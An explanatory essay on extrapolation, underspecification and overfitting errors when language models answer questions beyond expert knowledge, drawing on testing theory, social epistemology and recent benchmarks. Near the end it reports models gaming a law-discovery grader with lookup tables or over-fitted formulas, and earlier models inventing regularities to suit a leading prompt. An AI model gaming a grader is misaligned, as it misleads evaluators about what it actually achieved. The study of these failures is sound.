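# Detecting extrapolation errors when language models answer beyond the limits of expert knowledge

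## Using a language model inside a field and asking it what no expert knows

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Researchers ask these models two quite different kinds of question, as two cases show.

An engineer asks a model for the integral of x²e⁻ˣ from zero to infinity, and the model answers 2. A university student can confirm this by integrating by parts twice, and printed tables of integrals list it. Either check would also have exposed a wrong answer, such as 3.

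The engineer then asks the same model whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. This is the Goldbach conjecture, which no mathematician has proved or refuted since it was posed in 1742. The model returns a twelve-page argument that concludes "yes". Somewhere on page seven, the argument may assume that a step holds for all numbers because it holds for every number anyone has tried. The engineer can't look up the right answer or get it from a colleague.

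A wrong answer of that sort is an extrapolation error, meaning the model applied a learned pattern outside the range where the pattern holds. Models also make these errors on ordinary calculations, but in the Goldbach case nobody knows the right answer to check the result against.

### How a model learns and how researchers score it

*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) defines language models as statistical models of human language that can predict the next token (such as a word or character) in a text. Today's large models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the network over an enormous body of text. At each point it compares the network's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the numbers slightly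 to make that token more probable. Developers usually add further rounds of training in which people or a program score the model's answers, and the adjustments favour answers that scored well.

All of this depends on having something to compare with. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, writes the quantity that training tries to make small roughly as follows:

R(f) = average of L(f(x), y) over examples (x, y) from a source P

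Here x is an input, f is the model, y is the ground truth (the established correct answer), and L is a penalty that grows as f(x) gets further from y. No one has established the answer to the Goldbach question, so there is no y to put into the formula.

A model can get a low penalty by memorising its training examples. Researchers guard against this with a held-out test, in which they score the model on examples from the same source P that they kept out of training. Duede grants that a good held-out score gives inductive support for trusting the model on further examples from P, but adds that this support usually falls short of the standard for justifying a claim in scientific disciplines.

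People who build checks on models also need ground truth. Suppose a group collects 100 answers, of which 40 are correct, so the base rate is 40 per cent. The group's check passes 30 answers, and 24 of those are correct. The check's precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent. Its recall is the share of correct answers that it passes, 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. A check can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse. To compute either figure, the group has to know which answers are correct.

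In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and had models attempt them. Because they had no answer key, they built "validators", procedures that judge an answer without access to ground truth. The best model's answers passed on 75 of the questions (15 per cent). This pass rate does not measure the model's accuracy or the validator's precision, and the group relied on human reviewers to find out which of the 75 answers were right. To compare validators, they used *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions with known answers.

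### Three limits that do not coincide

An in-domain question is one whose answer experts in the field know or can establish by routine methods. For example, the product of 7,381,946 and 5,520,177 is an in-domain question even if nobody has ever computed it, because routine multiplication gives the answer. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, similarly describes an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs in a domain and the skills to apply it to new questions.

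A question is beyond-expertise if, when it is asked, no expert knows the answer and routine methods will not find it. A question can stop being beyond-expertise when somebody answers it. Such questions are not necessarily difficult, and some turn out to be easy once a person with the right training looks at them.

The limit of what any expert knows is separate from the limits of what the user knows and what the training data contain, but it is easy to confuse with either.

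The first two often differ. A nurse who cannot do the integral above is still asking an in-domain question. The boundary can be hard to draw in practice, as the collection made by Nie and colleagues shows. They began with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites and kept only those that were at least two years old, had drawn many readers and had no answers. They concede that someone may have solved a given question elsewhere. Some entries ask for the title of a book from a half-remembered plot, which anyone who has the book could answer, so two years without an answer shows only that the readers of that page did not know it.

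Expert knowledge and training data differ in both directions. If a mathematician proved a theorem last week and has told nobody, a question about it is in-domain because an expert knows the answer, but no training text contains that answer. First Proof, a test of models on research mathematics, used questions of this kind. In the other direction, two papers from fields whose members never read each other's work may together imply an answer that nobody has worked out. One of the groups writing in Binz and colleagues points out that language models can draw on a broader range of literature than any individual researcher could. The data may also contain wrong answers, such as the many amateur proofs of Goldbach's conjecture on the web.

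We distinguish these limits because the training data affect how likely the model is to go wrong, while whether anyone can catch the error by comparison depends on what experts know. The model may well fail on the unpublished theorem, but the one person who knows the theorem can see the error and point it out.

### Answers that people can check now, later or not at all

Even when no expert knows the answer to a question, people may be able to recognise a correct answer when they see it. For example, if a model proposes two smaller numbers as the factors of a 600-digit number that no one has factored, a computer can multiply them and show whether the answer is right in less than a second. We call such questions "checkable on delivery".

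Events or experiments will settle other questions. For example, a model might predict that a compound nobody has made will conduct electricity without resistance below 40 kelvin. A laboratory can test this by making the compound and cooling it. Until then, the prediction is unconfirmed, even if the reasoning behind it looks good.

A third group of questions has no known check, such as whether the western Roman Empire would have lasted another century without its epidemics. Historians can make better or worse arguments about this, but no archive records what would have happened.

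Whether an answer can be checked on delivery depends on its form as well as on the kind of question. If a model answers only "yes" when asked whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, the reader has nothing to check. A 1,000-page proof of an open conjecture can be checked in principle, since each step either follows or does not. But unlike the factored number, it might take a handful of specialists years to check, and they might finish unsure. If the model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so the length matters much less.

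Events will eventually settle a forecast for 2060, but someone who has to act on it in 2026 cannot yet check it that way. Some forecasts are never settled. A model's prediction of sea levels under a certain treaty, for example, will prove neither right nor wrong if the treaty never takes effect. Forecasts that give a probability are also hard to check, because a single outcome can hardly refute "30 per cent".

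In moral philosophy, a model might conclude that adding a happy person to the world makes the world better, other things being equal. Philosophers disagree about this, and no measurement will settle it. A reader can still check the model's essay for invalid inferences, misreported authors, and premises that contradict the conclusion, but finding no errors would not show that the conclusion is true. Nie and colleagues left such questions out of their test. One of their filters dropped any question whose answer the screening model did not judge objective and verifiable. That is a sensible way to build a test, but its results don't cover questions like this one.

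### What catches an error in ordinary use

The same engineer now asks for a formula for how far a steel beam sags under a load at its centre, and a short program to compute it. The correct formula for a beam resting freely on two supports is PL³/48EI, where P is the load, L the length, E the stiffness of the steel and I a number for the shape of the cross-section. If the model writes 24 instead of 48, every result will be twice the correct value.

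The engineer's own expectation is the easiest check. She knows roughly how much beams sag, so she would reject an answer of two metres, but she might miss an error of a factor of two. A colleague who glances at the screen may remember that the constant in the formula is 48. If neither notices the error, they can still find it by checking the formula in a handbook. Running the program catches fewer errors than people tend to assume, because a typing mistake will crash it but a wrong constant will go unnoticed unless someone tests a case with a known result. Finally, a load test can reveal the error when the beam sags half as far as predicted and someone rechecks the calculation.

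None of these checks is very reliable alone. They work because there are several and each relies, directly or indirectly, on access to the right answer.

Even so, experts miss some errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged a model's answers to questions about papers they had written, which are about the most favourable conditions for catching errors. In one case the model described the first trials of a microphone array. A specialist in language software marked the answer as lacking detail. The domain expert saw that the model had left out the main early test, from which most of the lessons about the array came, and also marked a problem with the order of events. From 68 questions and answers, three experts and their collaborators derived a list of 20 error patterns,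 which they then tried on ten more scientists. Those ten noticed wrong and incomplete answers unaided, but tended to miss subtle fabrications and faulty citations until they had the list in front of them. The study is small and gives no error rate.

When a question goes beyond what experts know, no handbook has the answer. A colleague can no longer compare the model's answer with a known one, but can still look for a bad step in the reasoning, which is slower. A program still crashes on bad syntax, and a test case with a known result still helps where one exists. A physical check, such as whether a beam holds, is possible only where an experiment or event will settle the question, and by then other people may have relied on the answer.

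Expectation is unusual because it remains available as a sense of what is plausible but becomes less trustworthy. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, gives the example of early image generators that drew hands with six fingers, an error everyone caught because everyone knows what hands look like. He argues that this familiarity is missing at the frontier of science, where errors will probably go unnoticed. He adds a difficulty that has no parallel in the beam case. An output that falls between the known patterns may be a mistake or a discovery, so filtering out everything unfamiliar would also remove the discoveries.

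### Programs whose right output nobody knows

Elaine Weyuker described this problem in software testing in her 1982 paper "On Testing Non-Testable Programs". Most writing about testing assumed that the tester had an oracle, meaning a person or mechanism that can decide whether a program's output is correct. Weyuker thought this assumption was often unrealistic. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if deciding whether the output is correct would take an extraordinary amount of time. The 1,000-page proof would meet the second condition. Weyuker's plainest example is a program written to find an answer its author doesn't know.

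She concluded that testers still have options. They can have a second team independently write another program to the same specification and compare the outputs; she called the second program a pseudo-oracle. They can run the original program on simple inputs with known results. Often they can also tell that an output is wrong without knowing the right one, as when a program reports a negative length.

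Each remedy can miss errors. If two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because both teams misread the specification in the same way. Success on simple inputs is evidence of success on hard ones only if the program behaves the same way on both, which nobody has tested. Checking for impossible outputs catches some errors but misses most, because most wrong outputs are possible.

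Weyuker's testers also had a specification and could read the program, advantages that users of language models lack. As Duede describes, every number in a neural network can be inspected, but in general nobody can translate those numbers into a rule that a person could follow and criticise.

### Judging an expert from outside

A user who cannot check the answer or read the program can only judge the source. Goldman asks how a layperson could have good reason to believe one supposed expert over another when the two disagree. Experts can compare a rival's opinions with their own, but a layperson has no opinions in the field worth comparing. On a beyond-expertise question, specialists can't make that comparison either, at least for the answer itself, so they are in roughly the same position as Goldman's layperson.

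Goldman calls a statement esoteric if an outsider cannot determine whether it is true, and exoteric if the outsider can. He considers five sources of evidence about experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Arguments between experts are of limited help to an outsider, who cannot judge most of the premises. The outsider can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counts this as some evidence of superior expertise, but he warns against reading much into quickness and smoothness, which a well-coached witness can have without mastering the subject. The warning applies more strongly to a language model, because its answers are fluent by default.

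On agreement, he works out when a second opinion adds anything. Let H be the claim, X the event that one expert believes H, and Y the event that another believes it. The two opinions together shift the odds on H by this factor:

[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

Suppose the first expert accepts 80 per cent of true claims of this sort and 20 per cent of false ones. The expert's acceptance is then four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, so someone who began at even odds should move to 80 per cent. If a second, equally good expert independently accepts the claim, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if the second expert believes whatever the first believes, the second's agreement adds nothing. Goldman shows that the second expert need not always agree for this to happen. One who agrees only 40 per cent of the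 time also adds nothing if agreement is just as likely when the first expert is wrong as when the first is right. Two language models trained on much the same text may be in that position, and we cannot tell whether they are by counting how many models agree.

Goldman thinks track records may be the outsider's best evidence. An outsider who cannot score an expert's present answer may still be able to score past ones, because a statement can be esoteric, or beyond his ability to check, at one time and exoteric, or within it, at another. Most people today could only guess whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day can look up and see. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some method that others lack. Luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one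 medicine from tens of thousands.

Judging a model by its track record works well for two of the three groups of beyond-expertise question. A model that repeatedly factors numbers nobody had factored, or correctly predicts the results of experiments before anyone runs them, builds a record that outsiders can check. Questions with no known check produce no such record, because outsiders can never verify the answers. ALM's success on some questions may also be poor evidence about others, just as an astronomer's correct eclipse predictions don't show that the astronomer is right about the origin of the universe. Because a language model answers questions on everything, someone has to decide which past successes bear on the question at hand, and that takes some of the expertise that was missing in the first place. Goldman's own conclusion is mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

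### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Duede offers a way around the problem that does not require trusting the source. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which people come upon an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is correct. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and the dream need not be reliable. Duede claims that the opacity of neural networks does harm when people treat the output as a finding, but not when the output only directs their attention and they establish the finding by other means.

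One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity, the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities, and on held-out knots it was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for chance. Some link had to exist. They then measured which inputs mattered most to the prediction and found three. From those three the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it related to the signature. The conjecture was false as it stood: they constructed unusual knots that violated it. They amended it and proved the result, which states that for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot K,

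|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj (the injectivity radius) measures, roughly, how tight that space gets at its narrowest. The theorem rests on its proof. One could delete the network and lose nothing from the justification. It is also worth noticing that the first guess failed in much the way an extrapolation error fails, by going wrong on cases unlike the typical ones, and that mathematicians caught it because they could build such cases and look.

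In the other case, a neural network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would strike. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all of the variation in its predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these three were relevant. According to Duede, the revised theory is justified by its fit with physical principles and its own success at prediction, regardless of how the network worked internally.

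Both results could be checked independently of the network. A proof could establish the knot conjecture, and records of real earthquakes could test the revised theory. Where no check is known, the advice to use the model for discovery and justify the result by other means does not help with the justification. Language models also blur Duede's distinction between discovery and justification. A network that outputs a predicted signature does not appear to have proved anything, whereas a language model asked about Goldbach delivers the conjecture and an apparent justification in the same document. If the proof is sound, the model's opacity is irrelevant, as Duede would have it, but an unsound proof may still look like a justification to anyone who does not work through it.

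Duede acknowledges in a footnote that his argument assumes no one has found grounds for trusting a network's outputs other than its inner logic or its past accuracy. Computational reliabilism aims to supply such grounds. *Beyond transparency* (2025) contrasts it with the view that justification must come from examining the inside of an algorithm. On the reliabilist view, an opaque process can justify belief if it is reliable and people have good indicators that it is. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists three kinds of indicators from the philosopher Juan Durán's version: the system's technical robustness, its use of accepted theory or expert assessment within established knowledge, and its acceptance by different communities.

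Beyond-expertise questions cause trouble for the middle indicator because they lack established knowledge. Rathkopf, himself a reliabilist, concedes much of this. He argues that science can tolerate models that make things up, because researchers embed them in workflows that use independent knowledge of the subject to filter or qualify the output. But he holds that people can build such workflows only where knowledge of the subject is already sufficiently mature. His condition does not rule out every beyond-expertise question, since a field with mature knowledge may still contain open questions, as the knot case shows. It does suggest that the prospects worsen the further a question is from what the field understands.

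### Collaborator or tool

How much checking a model needs depends partly on what kind of thing one thinks it is. Binz and colleagues asked four groups of scientists about this and published their replies to one another. Much of the evidence in the exchange is now outdated because it comes from around 2023, when models often failed to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing code, but the arguments about responsibility are less dated.

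Schulz and colleagues regard a language model as more like a knowledgeable research assistant than a piece of software. Assistants make mistakes too, and plagiarise, and now and then fabricate. Science already has rules for this: check what you receive, whatever its source, and take responsibility for what you publish. They see no need for new ones. (GPT-4 wrote the first draft of their contribution from the notes of a meeting.)

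Bender, Bergstrom and West reject the comparison. They argue that a language model represents how word forms are distributed in text, and has no access to the information people get from reading it. They add that a tool, unlike a person, cannot learn from its errors or answer for them. They think readers are badly placed to judge the output because people automatically make sense of fluent prose. They would prefer small specialised models that researchers evaluate on the exact task they will be used for. They also note that no published study had measured how much effort researchers need to fact-check a model's text, or how accurately they do it under pressure. Schulz and colleagues reply that this description leaves out the later rounds of training, and that people adopt general-purpose models because building a separate tool for every job costs too much.

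Marelli and colleagues welcome scientists' use of the models but, like Bender's group, object to the word "collaborator". They point out that a student, unlike a model, can be asked for her reasons and held accountable for them. They add that nobody understands why or when models make errors, "especially on the edges of knowledge", where the training text is arguably thinner. Botvinick and Gershman argue that people should keep choosing the problems, however capable the systems become, and that human understanding should remain a goal of basic science. In their view, calling a model a collaborator in the full sense would mean granting it something like personhood. Schulz and colleagues disagree about the choice of problems, and ask why scientists should refuse help from a system that proved good at picking fruitful topics.

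The disagreement matters less for in-domain questions, because both views of the model include a working check. A model treated as an assistant is checked by a supervisor who knows the field, and one treated as a specialised tool can be tested against an answer key. Neither check works fully beyond expert knowledge. Schulz and colleagues advise using a model to complement one's own expertise and judgement, but on the Goldbach question the supervisor has judgement and no answer. Bender and colleagues want evaluation on the specific task, which requires ground truth for that task. The advice that transfers best comes from Marelli's group, which suggests that researchers fix their quality criteria and verification methods before they use the model. Researchers who do this will at least learn whether any check exists before they read a persuasive twelve-page answer.

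The collaborator picture also assumes that the assistant does some checking itself. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tested this assumption by running three leading models, each in two software frameworks that let it plan and act, on tasks from eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation and the identification of chemical structures from spectra. The agents routinely ignored evidence they had gathered, settled on hypotheses without testing them, and failed to revise them when the data contradicted them. A supervisor who knows the correct structure can catch a wrong answer by comparing the two. When no one knows the structure, the tests the agent skipped are among the few checks available.

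## What extrapolation and overfitting errors are

The engineer's beam formula, PL³/48EI, works well for a steel beam under a moderate load at room temperature. If she enters a load heavy enough to bend the steel permanently, the formula still gives a number, but the beam sags further than that. This is an extrapolation error because the load is outside the range where the formula holds. That range is hard to define, and researchers do so in two ways.

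One definition of extrapolation is geometric. Suppose 200 tests support the formula, with loads from 1 to 10 kilonewtons and beams from 2 to 6 metres long. Each test is a point on a chart of load against length. The convex hull of the tests is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A prediction is interpolation if its point lies inside the band and extrapolation if it lies outside. With only one variable, the hull is the range from the smallest tested value to the largest.

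The 200 tests support the formula for steel that springs back, rests freely on two supports, and is at room temperature. Under the other definition, using the formula when any of these conditions fails is extrapolation, whatever the load and length.

The two definitions can classify the same beam differently. A load of 5 kilonewtons on a 4-metre beam is in the middle of the chart, but if the building is on fire, the hot steel is less stiff and the formula predicts too small a sag. The hull doesn't show this because nobody recorded the temperature. A load of 11 kilonewtons is outside the hull, but the formula still works if the steel springs back.

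The fire is also a distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a model's training or testing and the cases people now use it on. A shift does not always cause errors. For example, the formula works just as well if the tests used grey beams and the building has green ones.

### Whether nearly every prediction is extrapolation

The hull is easy to picture with two variables, but a small photograph has thousands. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that once each example consists of more than about 100 numbers, a new example almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones. On the geometric definition, then, every working image classifier is extrapolating. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition and remarked that high-dimensional data require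 extrapolation even without a distribution shift.

Part of their case is a theorem from 1988. If you draw N points at random from a ball in d dimensions and then draw one more, the probability that the new point lies in the convex hull of the others depends on N. As d grows, this probability goes to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 numbers per picture and only 50,000 training pictures.

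Balestriero and colleagues also tested real photographs, which are not distributed like random points in a ball. They passed the pictures through a trained network that turns each one into 512 numbers, and kept a few of those numbers, chosen at random. With 10 numbers, 92 per cent of CIFAR's test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures, but the share dropped to 21 per cent with 20 numbers and to zero with 30. Since networks of this kind classify pictures well, the group concluded that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a prediction will be right, and called for better definitions of extrapolation.

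Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, agree that test pictures lie outside the convex hull of the training data, but they keep the concept of extrapolation and narrow it to cases within the scope of that data. A classifier of everyday objects may label a liver scan "truck" with full confidence, but this doesn't count as extrapolation under their definition because nobody should expect the classifier to read liver scans.

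Within that scope, they think the distance from the hull matters. CIFAR's test pictures lie outside the hull by 1 to 27 per cent of its diameter, averaging 10 per cent. When they replaced each picture with the nearest point on the hull, a classifier's accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to 33 per cent, so whatever put the pictures outside the hull also helped make them recognisable. *Over-parameterization* (2022) responds to Balestriero and colleagues similarly, arguing that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even when each picture is reduced to 64 numbers.

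*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) makes the more direct challenge. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into the fewest numbers that would still describe it. Only a few were needed, and better networks needed fewer. In this smaller space, most test samples lay inside the hull of the training data. Yousefzadeh and Mollick had written that there was no evidence for any such space. The hull definition therefore has a weakness, because whether a prediction counts as extrapolation depends on which numbers are used to describe the example.

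Bonnasse-Gahot adds that being inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion. For example, if 1,000 training points lie on a circle, a new point on the circle between two of them is outside the hull, because the straight line joining its neighbours passes inside the arc. Yet the new point is much like its neighbours, while the centre of the circle is inside the hull and resembles none of the training points.

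The definition by conditions is a better guide to where errors will occur, but it is harder to apply. Anyone with the data can compute a hull, but someone has to know about steel to know that temperature matters to a beam. When a question is beyond their expertise, experts may not know which conditions matter, let alone whether they hold.

### Rules that agree wherever anyone has looked

Consider two rules:

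y = x

y = x + 0.01(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

At x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 one of the brackets is zero, so the rules agree exactly. Between x = 1 and x = 4 they never differ by more than about 0.01. But at x = 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 40.24.

Suppose a laboratory measures y for values of x between 1 and 4, with instruments accurate to 0.05, and holds back some of the measurements as a test. The rules y = x and y = x + 0.01(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) both pass, because they differ by at most 0.01 in that range. More measurements from the same range would not help tell them apart. Better instruments would, but other rules would still be too close to distinguish. For example, replacing 0.01 with 0.0001 makes the difference between the rules a hundred times smaller in the measured range, yet at x = 100 they give 100 and about 9,134.

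D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found such models in image recognition, medicine and language processing, and showed that they could behave very differently once people used them elsewhere.

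Most people would choose y = x because it is simpler, and here that seems sensible. But the simplest rule can also be wrong, as a problem associated with the mathematician Leo Moser shows. The problem is to count the regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points marked on it and no three lines cross at the same spot inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests that each new point doubles the number, but six points give 31 regions rather than 32.

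The correct count for n points is

1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24

This equals the sum of the first five entries in a row of Pascal's triangle, the triangle of numbers in which each entry is the sum of the two above it. The row for five points is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, which has five entries and adds up to 16. Every full row adds up to a power of two, so the doubling rule is correct up to five points. The row for six points is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, which adds up to 32, but the formula leaves out the last entry and gives 31. For ten points, the doubling rule predicts 512 regions, but there are 256.

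The five counts that suggested the doubling rule are all exact, so measurement error didn't cause the mistake. The rule is also simpler than the true formula. A person can catch the mistake by drawing the sixth point and counting, or by finding the proof. If they can do neither, the rule looks as good as it did after five points.

### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the same thing in a neural network. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns, then trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. The network scored above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen, where 1 is a perfect match.

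Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Anyone who knows the law can calculate the force from the same information that gives the orbit. So the group trained the network a little further, this time to predict forces, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

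They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not depend on distance. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible. The network seems to have learned shortcuts that were good enough for predicting positions.

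In their experiment with the board game Othello, they took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong in a way that left the list of legal next moves correct, so a model may not need an accurate board to predict legal moves.

Networks of this type may still be able to learn the law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how Vafa's group had represented the positions. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, which it never did well. Liu's group used a simpler version of the problem, gave their networks continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

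What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while a network given only the last two did the reverse. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network Keplerian, after Kepler, who described the orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them.

The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions because it was less affected by noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by test score would have picked the one that had not learned the force. That network would do well until it was applied to orbits that are not ellipses, such as those of two heavy planets pulling on each other. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better on unfamiliar cases.

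They also detected the force by searching the network's internal numbers for it, so they had to know what to look for. Vafa and colleagues had warned that finding a quantity inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Neither method would help much with a law that nobody has discovered.

### Laws that fit and are wrong

Those were small networks built for one task. Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other points were poor. The trial was small, with five solar systems per model.

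In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models. They assembled 118 problems from current research in six disciplines and gave them to fourteen language models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. In one part of the test, each model received real data and had to propose a formula. They scored how well the formula fitted held-out data and, separately, whether it met scientific requirements taken from the published papers.

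Fit predicted the second score poorly. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid in about 54 per cent of cases, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. On one problem in nuclear physics, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance (a sharp peak in the response at a certain energy) that does not exist. Despite its good fit, the formula would have given wrong answers near that energy.

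In the other part, Huang and colleagues altered a published law, for example by adding a term to a formula for how the ground moves in an earthquake, and hid the new law inside a simulator. The models had to work out the law and could run experiments of their choice on the simulator. On a scale where 50 means recovering only the published part and 100 means recovering the whole law, GPT-6 averaged 72 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59. GPT-6's predecessor, GPT-5.5, averaged 58.

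Current models are therefore getting better at finding the structure behind the data, at least when researchers have hidden one there. But across the 118 problems, how well GPT-6 fit the real data had almost no relation to how well it recovered the altered law (a correlation of 0.06). Huang's group could measure this because they had written the hidden laws themselves.

### Patterns in random numbers

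A model can also apply a pattern that never had any support. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people suppose more order in the world than they find. The researchers showed five language models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked them to describe the regularity in one sentence. Some series were simple, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. Others were simple except for one number that was off by one, and 100 were random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49.

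All five models explained every evenly spaced series correctly. On the random series, an answer counted as a success if it either gave a rule that fitted or identified the series as random. The best model, o3, succeeded on 52 per cent, GPT-4.1 on 8 per cent and Llama 3.3 on none. Some proposed rules involved atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone codes, and did not fit the series.

The request to "explain the regularity" implies that there is one, so some of the errors may come from models going along with the question. When Ishikawa and colleagues added that the model could answer "random", o3's success rate on the random series rose to 94 per cent and GPT-4.1's to 83, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 30. The series with one wrong number remained harder, seemingly because models are more likely to claim a false regularity when a series is almost regular. For example, o4-mini succeeded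 on 97 per cent of the random series but only 46 per cent of those in which each number was a fixed multiple of the previous one, apart from the error.

The percentages are approximate because o3 graded the answers, including its own. It rejected 48 of its own 100 descriptions of random series. All five models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

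Most of these mistakes are easy to catch by comparing the rule with the five numbers. A rule that fits all five is more dangerous, and such a rule always exists. For example, a polynomial of degree four passes exactly through 54, 1, 78, 7 and 49. It predicts that the next number is 1,004, although the series contains only numbers from 1 to 99.

### Overfitting to the data and overfitting to the test

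That polynomial is an example of overfitting, which means fitting peculiarities of the available data, or of a test, that do not hold for new cases. The polynomial has five constants to match five numbers, so its perfect fit is not evidence that it is correct.

A held-out test is good at catching overfitting to data. One more number from the same series would almost certainly expose the polynomial. But a held-out test is much worse at catching extrapolation errors, because the held-out cases come from the same range as the training cases. The doubling rule for circles is exactly right for five points or fewer, so it doesn't overfit and would pass any test in that range.

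People can overfit to the test as well. Suppose 1,000 people answer a 20-question true-or-false quiz by tossing coins. The best of them will probably get about 17 right. If we pick that person as our expert and set a new quiz, we should expect a score of 10. The first quiz was a fair test of each person, but the winner's score overstates their ability because we used it to choose them. The same thing happens when developers try many versions of a model and keep whichever does best on a fixed set of questions.

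Overfitting to a grader means producing what the grader rewards without doing what it was supposed to measure. Huang and colleagues wanted scientific laws, but a model could get a good fit by submitting a lookup table of stored values, or a formula with so many fitted constants that it could match anything. They checked for such submissions and gave them no credit for validity. GPT-6 failed the check on one of 118 problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash on eleven.

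They could write that check because they had foreseen the trick. On a beyond-expertise question, a user who wants the best of 100 answers has to pick the one that some validator scores highest. This has the same problem as the coin-tossing quiz, and here nobody can set a second quiz.

### Other failures that look similar

Extrapolation is only one possible reason a model gives a bad answer. For example, a model might be asked how many regions a circle is divided into when lines connect every pair of six points on it and no three lines cross at the same point inside it. The correct answer is 31.

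A model that answers 32 because the earlier counts doubled has made an extrapolation error.

A model might answer 31 and cite a 1958 article that does not exist. The article is a fabricated fact, which a search of the journal would expose. Separating fabricated facts from extrapolation errors helps someone checking answers, because they can use a library to find out whether an article exists, but not whether an unproved rule holds. Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, objects to this separation. She argues that a made-up reference is itself extrapolation, because the model continues a series with a likely title, author and journal. This is a reasonable description of how the model produces the text, but in her sense a model also extrapolates when it writes a new poem, which is not an error.

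A model may answer 31 because the puzzle was in its training data. This contamination produces a false success, a correct answer that is no evidence the model could solve an unpublished puzzle. Huang and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models only the names of the variables in a problem, without any data, and asking for the formula. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 44 per cent of the best published formulas this way.

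A model that spaces the six points evenly will answer 30, because the three long diagonals of a regular hexagon meet at the centre, which removes one region. The count is correct for that arrangement, but the question excluded it, so the model has misread the question. On open questions, a misreading can also turn a hard problem into a trivial one.

Finally, the answer key may list 32 because the person who wrote it made the extrapolation error of trusting the doubling pattern. A model that correctly answers 31 then loses a mark.

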